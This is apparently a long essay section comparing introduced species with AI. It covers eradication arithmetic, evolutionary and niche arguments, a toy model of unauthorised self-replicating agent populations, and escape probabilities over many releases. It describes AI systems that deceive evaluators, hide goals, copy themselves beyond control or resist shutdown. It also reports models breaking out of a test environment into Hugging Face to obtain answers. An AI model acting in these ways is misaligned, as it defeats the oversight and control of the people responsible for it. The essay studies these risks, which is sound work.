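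Suppose ten animals escape, their number doubles every year, and a crew can remove 1,000 a year. If the crew starts after six years, there are 640 animals. The population grows to 1,280 over the next year, and the crew reduces it to 280. The year after, it grows to 560, and the crew removes them all. If the crew starts a year later, there are already 1,280 animals, and they increase to 2,560 over the next year. Removing 1,000 leaves 1,560, which is more than the 1,280 present when the crew started, so the population keeps growing. A second crew would extend the deadline for starting by only one year.

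Real populations stop doubling when they run out of space, and the last few animals are harder to catch than the first. Still, the campaigns that Pluess and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. In infested areas larger than 49 km², 47% of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months of someone noticing the problem, compared with 15% of those that began later. Some of that gap may be because authorities act fastest against pests they already know how to kill. Late campaigns can also succeed, as the second one against the coypu did, although the animals had been loose for about 50 years when it began.

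During a lag phase, people have more time to remove a species but see less reason to, because a plant that has stayed in a few gardens for decades looks harmless.

### People who want the species to stay

Someone usually wanted a deliberately introduced species, and may still want it when others want it removed. IPBES notes that the benefits often go to a few people while many others bear the costs, often much later. Suppose that 100 fish farmers each earn $50,000 a year from a species that costs a million households $10 a year each. The country loses a net $5 million a year, but each farmer has a strong reason to oppose a ban and hardly any household has a reason to campaign for one.

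Resistance to removal is likely to be strongest while a population is small, which is also when removal would cost the least. At that stage, the owners can show actual income from the species, while their opponents can only forecast harm.

Introduced animals can also be hard to control because people value them for reasons other than money. Hawaiians hunt introduced pigs for food, sport and ceremony, although the pigs help invasive plants spread through the rainforest. In Colombia, hippopotamuses descended from those in a drug trafficker's private zoo are hard to manage partly because people are fond of them.

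### The case against removal

Some ecologists think people are too quick to remove introduced species. Mark Davis and colleagues argued in 2011 for waiting until a species does noticeable harm. In 2024 Pereyra and colleagues accused invasion biologists of bias, and argued that eradication can be cruel and have bad results. Simberloff and colleagues describe both arguments and reject them.

The critics are right that most introduced species seem to do little damage, and Ricciardi and colleagues, who want governments to respond to invasions as they do to natural disasters, agree. Removing every introduced species would therefore waste a lot of money. New Zealand's conservation department spent about a fifth of its weed-control budget on programmes, only four of which had succeeded by 2008.

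Simberloff and colleagues compare introduced species to actinic keratoses, rough patches of skin that most doctors treat promptly even though only perhaps 0.6% a year turn cancerous. They add that many more eradications have helped native species than have harmed them. The comparison is persuasive for a small, new population, which people can often remove cheaply, but much weaker for one that has already spread.

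Suppose one new species in 20 would eventually do $5 million of damage, and trying to remove any of them costs $100,000. The expected damage is $250,000 per species, so an attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 40% chance of success. At the success rates Pluess and colleagues found, an attempt would be justified in small areas (67%) but not in large ones (33%), even if large campaigns cost no more. Waiting for evidence of harm avoids spending money on the 19 harmless species, but by then the harmful one may have spread too far to remove.

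Removing an introduced species can also cause damage. On Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, rangers had killed the last of the introduced cats by 2000. Rabbits, which the cats had hunted, multiplied and stripped hillsides of vegetation. Ecologists disagree about how much of the damage was due to the loss of the cats and how much to the declining effect of myxoma virus, which rangers had also been using to control the rabbits. A later project removed all the island's rabbits, rats and mice for about A$25 million.

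## Introduced species as evidence about AI, 2022 to 2026

Biologists had compared introduced species with engineered organisms, which are also living things. From 2022, writers on AI extended the comparison to software. They wrote mainly about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, and about whether people could keep control of agents more capable than themselves. They used introduced species as examples of extinction, evolution and population growth, but paid little attention to how often the people who introduced a species had lost control of it.

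### Four arguments from biology

A machine-learning researcher published the earliest argument in 2022. The researcher listed events that had killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, then looked at why other species had died out. The causes included invasive species, natural disasters, climate change and human hunters. Most either began on a huge scale or could grow to one, for example by self-replication. The researcher grouped AI with new diseases and invasive species because it can copy itself and adapt.

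The researcher used past wars, famines and epidemics to estimate a 5% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and guessed that AI would add another 10 percentage points. The researcher did not base either number on a count of species introductions.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses evolutionary theory to argue that competition can be expected to favour AI systems that behave selfishly, meaning in ways that help them spread at others' expense. Natural selection doesn't require DNA. It operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others. A selfish system might seem more useful than it is or be awkward to switch off. It needn't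 intend this, just as a parasite doesn't intend what it does. From this argument one can predict the direction in which AI will change, but not how fast.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff calculated rates while looking for base rates for the arrival of AI more capable than people. One reference class was the appearance of a newly capable species, which covered humans, apes, primates and invasive mammals. Invasive mammals were included because they bring new abilities to the places they invade. Some of the estimates are below.

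| Newcomer | Effect on other species |
|---|---|
| Humans | 50% of large animal species died out |
| An average great ape species (the human figure divided by eight) | 6% |
| An average primate species (the human figure divided by 450) | 0.1% |
| One introduced mammal predator | A given island bird's chance of extinction rose by 0.6 percentage points |
| One introduced mammal herbivore | No increase |

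Freitas-Groff adjusted such figures to match 50 years of AI activity, assuming that AI would act faster than people. The weighted arithmetic mean was 6.7% and the weighted geometric mean was 0.5%. The arithmetic mean is about thirteen times larger because a few high estimates raise it much more than they raise the geometric mean. For example, 50% and 0.02% have an arithmetic mean of 25% and a geometric mean of 1%. The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the estimates is right but can't tell which. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the results as a starting point for further argument.

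In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used invasive species to respond to the hope that people and AI agents could reach an arrangement that suits both. They argued that these arrangements last only while each side needs the other or can hurt it. A predator that needs its prey, for example, would harm itself by hunting it to extinction. They considered invasive species a closer comparison than predators and prey because developers build AI to do people's work, which puts it in the same niche (the role a species fills and the resources it uses). Native species that face a stronger competitor for their niche tend to end up in a smaller role, if they survive.

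### Harm to natives and loss of control

All four arguments are about what a newcomer does to those already there, not whether its introducers kept control of it. The numbers for these two questions can be very different, even for the same kind of animal. About 79% of introduced mammals established populations, while each introduced predator raised a given island bird's chance of extinction by only 0.6 percentage points. The 79% isn't a rate of lost control, since many introducers wanted their mammals to establish. The 0.6 figure measures added extinction risk to island birds, so a developer who took it as the chance of losing control of an AI system would be mistaken.

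The highest estimates involve no introducer, since nobody released the first humans into the Americas or hoped to confine them. The loss of half the large animals there is evidence of what a capable newcomer can do, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have confined it.

Harm and loss of control can also occur separately with AI. If a copy of a model runs where its developer can't reach it, the developer has lost control of it, even if the copy only wastes electricity. A system that does exactly what its owner asks can still cause great harm.

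Most of the harm from Espeut's mongooses fell on native birds and reptiles. If AI agents displaced people, the developers who introduced them would belong to the species being harmed. Developers therefore have a reason for caution that Espeut lacked, though it is weaker if one company collects the profit and everyone shares the danger.

The niche argument doesn't fit the worst cases of introduced species. Biologists blame the mongoose and the rosy wolfsnail for driving native animals extinct by eating them, not by competing with them. Neither depended on a single kind of prey, so a predator's need for prey protects any one species less than Bengio and colleagues suggest. The seven-spot ladybird fits their argument better, since it eats the same food as the native ladybirds it may have displaced.

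### A threshold for growing populations

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, took an equation from ecology rather than a set of cases. Their model describes a population of AI agents that run without permission and try to add members. A new agent counts as a member only if it can help add more. The population loses members when, for example, they use up their computing budget or someone detects them and shuts them down. It grows when additions exceed losses.

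Suppose a population has *N* agents, and an attempt to add more succeeds with probability *p*. A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and the population loses a share μ of its agents each period. The expected additions are κ*pN* and the expected losses are μ*N*, so the population grows on average if *p* is greater than μ/κ.

If the agents work alone, *p* is the same for ten agents as for ten thousand. The size of the population then makes no difference to whether it grows. If they cooperate, *p* can rise with *N*, because they can divide the work and share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka use the formula

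*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β),

where *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. A small group may then shrink while a larger group of the same agents grows, as with the Allee effect in released birds.

In their worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate, but growth requires 20%. With β at 0.035, doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so the threshold is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table shows additions and losses on the assumption that a success adds one agent for every two existing ones and that 10% of agents are lost in each period.

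| Agents | Chance of success | Expected additions | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 111 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

The laboratory would see a group that was bound to shrink, and might wrongly conclude that any number of these agents was safe. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. They propose increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions and measuring success at each step.

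The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results from a security benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the settings. With everything else unchanged, those values give thresholds from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. Each fit used only three data points, and the benchmark didn't measure whether agents could add members. Better defences could also raise the threshold considerably. If they increased the share lost in each period from 10% to 15%, the threshold in the example would rise from 463 agents to about 21,000.

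The model also assumes that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one and that it never runs short of computers. Both assumptions favour growth. In a version where agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents. In another, where the benefit of cooperation levels off, the population may not grow at any size. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory, and it does not establish whether any existing population is near a threshold.

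*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also uses ecological models and derives three indicators of risk from them. This approach depends less on whether AI resembles introduced species such as rabbits or toads, but it requires measurements of AI systems for its equations, which the history of introductions can't provide.

### Who controls the copying

Rabbits breed without human approval, whereas people usually decide whether to run another copy of an AI model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes this as a direct way to influence how AI evolves, because people choose which systems to deploy, fund and replicate. They can favour the helpful ones and restrict the rest.

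*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in April 2026, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal that July with *Domesticated, not feral*, which argues that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. Stuff, a technology magazine, counters that a domesticated system could still escape and go feral.

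Biologists had a similar dispute in the 1980s, when some compared engineered organisms to maize and others to introduced species. The history of farming suggests that what breeders select for matters as well as how much control they have. Selection made wheat dependent on farmers, while pasture researchers looked for grasses that could survive without tending, and many of those became weeds.

AI developers select for systems that follow instructions, which is like selecting wheat that holds its grain. They also select for agents that can work for long periods without supervision, which is closer to selecting a pasture grass. Hendrycks expects competition to push developers towards greater autonomy, as do Bengio and colleagues. If they are right, AI could become harder to control while people are still selecting its traits.

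Penalties for bad behaviour can also favour systems that avoid the penalties. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models four inherited types of behaviour, which it calls self-direction, compliance, display and escape. Penalties make self-direction less successful than compliance. But a display system avoids them by convincing the people checking it that it is aligned when it isn't, and an escape system avoids them by copying itself where those people have no control. Similarly, each outbreak of myxomatosis in Australia favoured the rabbits that resisted it.

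An AI model also can't run without chips and electricity, which people own and can disconnect. The budgerigars on Tresco similarly bred only because people fed and sheltered them. But suitable computers are far more common than people willing to feed parrots, and a copy running on someone else's machine doesn't depend on its original developer.

Computer viruses show that software can persist despite this dependence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. It uses them to illustrate that losing control of AI would not necessarily be catastrophic. Viruses and the naturalised coconut palm both show that something permanent need not be a disaster. Viruses are weaker evidence about capable agents, because an ordinary virus can't devise a new plan when someone blocks it. The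 report also says that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms.

### Editing, switching off and testing

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the argument that people should be wary of building anything smarter than themselves because the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith mainly objects that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

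The objection also applies to introduced species. Mungomery could choose which toads to bring to Queensland, but he couldn't change what toads eat. A developer can retrain a model that behaves badly and replace every copy on the company's own machines.

Carlsmith treats whether this control will be sufficient as a further question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI systems as "grown" rather than "designed". Developers often reward a model for preferred behaviour and penalise the rest, which may change what it does without changing the goals behind it. They can also directly change its internal workings. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes both methods as only moderately dependable.

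Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained to find the exit from a maze, with a green arrow marking the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows, in which case it will go to the arrow in a new maze even if the exit is elsewhere. The tamarisk beetle's response to day length failed in a similar way, because a reliable sign of winter in northern China was misleading further south.

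A developer could retrain the maze system, which wasn't possible with the beetles, but only after someone noticed the error. Retraining also doesn't change copies that other people hold.

Shutdown has the same limit. A developer can switch off every copy on the company's machines, as OpenAI (2026) did with an internal prototype after a security incident in July, whereas nobody could do this with rabbits. But people may not want to switch a system off. Hendrycks argues that systems built into an organisation's daily work are more likely to survive because removing them is inconvenient. Introduced species were similarly protected by people who hunted them, farmed them or were fond of them.

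A capable agent might also resist. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid cleanup, whereas an agent with the wrong goals might. Introduced species provide little evidence on this point. Rabbits evolved resistance to a virus, but the last coypus in East Anglia did not know of the plan to remove them.

AI is also easier to test than an insect. Developers can put the same model through thousands of situations, reset it after each one, and rerun any test that gives a worrying result. Most people who released animals before the 1970s ran no tests on native wildlife.

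An insect in quarantine doesn't hide its diet, but Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI agent weaker than people would have reason to hide goals that conflicted with human goals. They cite experiments in which AI systems deceived people. An agent that did well on a test could therefore be safe or just good at passing tests. The model by Crawley and Tanaka gives a separate reason for doubt, since a test on a few agents may not predict what thousands would do together. The small bentgrass trials had a similar weakness.

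A new AI model lacks a track record, as does a plant that nobody has moved before. Assessors can partly make up for this by comparing the model with its predecessor, much as they compare an engineered plant with its unmodified parent. The comparison is less useful when the new model can do things the old one couldn't.

### Speed, intelligence and commercial pressure

It took 40 years for researchers to publish the first survey of the cane toad's effect on Queensland's native animals. AI could change much faster. Hendrycks imagines many generations of AI passing within minutes. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, a news report on the paper by Müller and colleagues, notes that digital systems could share a learned behaviour at once. Each toad has to inherit its long legs, but if one AI system found a way to escape human control, the others could learn it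 immediately.

Faster growth mainly reduces the time available to respond. In the earlier example, a crew removing animals could succeed if it started after six doublings of the population but not after seven. That gives the crew six years to start if the population doubles yearly, but only six days if it doubles daily, even if the crew also works 365 times as fast.

One advantage of faster change is that problems may come to light sooner. A woody plant can take more than a century to start spreading, but a common fault in an AI system that millions of people use may show up within days. The highest estimates of speed depend on the assumption that AI can improve itself without waiting for people. Copying a model is quick, but developers still plan and pay for much of the work that makes the next one better.

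AI differs from introduced species most in intelligence. People lost control of kudzu and the rosy wolfsnail, neither of which plans, so people can clearly lose control of something much less intelligent than themselves. The species record has very little information about how much harder it would be to control something more intelligent. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking that the species figures are too low as a guide to AI because AI may be more intelligent, but says they could also be too high because people may get to design it. Carlsmith warns against assuming that greater intelligence always brings control. Chimpanzees, for example, are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

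David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that comparing AI with disease could make AI look easier to manage than it is. Human bodies are fairly fixed targets with evolved defences, and governments have reporting rules and laboratory standards for dangerous microbes. AI could do harm through computer networks, politics, infrastructure or the economy, and few of these systems are known to be robust. Manheim also found no comparable standards for AI.

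This objection is weaker for introduced species, because for much of the record the people who introduced them had no standards either. Espeut, for example, needed little more than a ship and some encouraging letters to carry out his introduction.

One reader replied to Manheim that adding up the similarities and differences between two things makes no sense, because an analogy can be good for one point and bad for another. By that standard, the cane toad is good evidence that experts can agree to release a species without testing for harm, but poor evidence about whether an AI agent would resist being shut down.

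The analogy probably works best for commercial pressure, because that pressure acts on people in both cases. Nurseries and seed companies sold plants that spread, and left others to pay for the damage. Bengio and colleagues describe AI companies competing for enormous profits and governments competing for military advantage, which tempts both to accept more risk. Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded several properties that made older AI systems easier to understand.

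Companies also have reasons to make AI safe, since a business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files. But this incentive protects customers better than it protects anyone else. Graziers, similarly, had much less reason to reject a grass that invaded a neighbouring nature reserve than one that poisoned their cattle.

### A low rate over many releases

A risk of losing control that is small for one release can become large over many. If each release has a 1% chance of escape and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 100 releases is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For *n* independent releases, each with probability *r* of escape, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

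| Chance per release | 10 releases | 100 releases | 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Fewer than 1% of the 512 agents released to control weeds did serious harm to other plants, but by the higher count that was still four agents. People had imported rabbits to mainland Australia more than 90 times before one introduction led to the invasion of the continent. Whether a single escape matters depends on what escapes, since people can pull up one stray garden shrub, but one successful population of rabbits was enough to invade Australia.

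For AI, the result also depends on what counts as a release. A company might publish three models in a year and run a million copies of each. If each model had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape that year would be about 3%. If each copy had an independent 1% chance, at least one escape would be almost certain. An escape rate is therefore hard to use without knowing whether it applies to a model, a customer's use of the model or a single task.

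Copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, however, because they share the same flaws. In the extreme case, 1% of models have a flaw that makes every copy escape. If a company releases 100 copies of one model, the chance of at least one escape is then 1%, compared with 63% if the copies were independent, but if one copy escapes, all 100 do. The expected number of escapes is one in both cases. Identical copies are therefore better if any single escape would be a disaster, and worse if the main danger is many systems failing together. Hendrycks makes a similar point about farmers, who plant different varieties so that one disease can't destroy the whole field.

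Copies also meet different circumstances, so a shared flaw may not affect all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and each copy of a flawed model has a 10% chance of escaping. Each copy's overall chance of escaping is still 1%. If the model is flawed, about ten of 100 copies will escape, and at least one almost certainly will. The chance of at least one escape among 100 copies is therefore about 10%.

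Early experience is much more informative in this example than it would be with unrelated releases. If the first 50 copies cause no trouble, the chance that the model has the flaw falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. A developer could also fix the flaw in all its copies of the model at once.

But this is reassuring only if the early copies meet the conditions that reveal the flaw. Bradford pears could have looked like a success on 50 streets until nurseries sold other varieties and wild seedlings appeared. An AI flaw that depends on a new tool, or on thousands of agents working together, could likewise stay hidden in every copy until those conditions arise.

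### What tests of AI can add

OpenAI lost control of its models when they left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. OpenAI deactivated its prototype after the incident. The case is direct evidence about AI, but a single case can't show how often developers lose control. Repeated tests can, because the testers know how many times they ran the system and how often it exceeded its limits.

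Suppose an assessor treats the record of introduced species as equivalent to about 20 trials of an AI system, two of which ended in escape, so the starting estimate is 10%. The developer then runs the system in 500 realistic trials, and it leaves its permitted limits in five. Adding these trials to the original 20 gives 7 out of 520, or 1.3%. If an updated version left its limits in 50 of 500 trials, the same calculation would give 10%. The species record is the same in both calculations, so it can't show that the update made the system worse.

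The choice of twenty is a judgement, but the number should be small when the comparison is this loose. Relevant tests should therefore outweigh the analogy as they accumulate, whether their results are good or bad. Freitas-Groff likewise recommends using reference classes to start a discussion rather than end it. Regulators of engineered plants took a similar step when they moved from general comparisons to case-by-case assessment.

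The 500 trials deserve this much weight only if they resemble actual use. They deserve less if the system behaves differently when tested, if customers will run thousands of copies together, or if its successor is far more capable. They also can't rule out rare failures. A system with a true escape rate of about 0.6% would still complete 500 trials without an escape about 5% of the time, and 1,000 independent releases of it would almost certainly include at least one escape.
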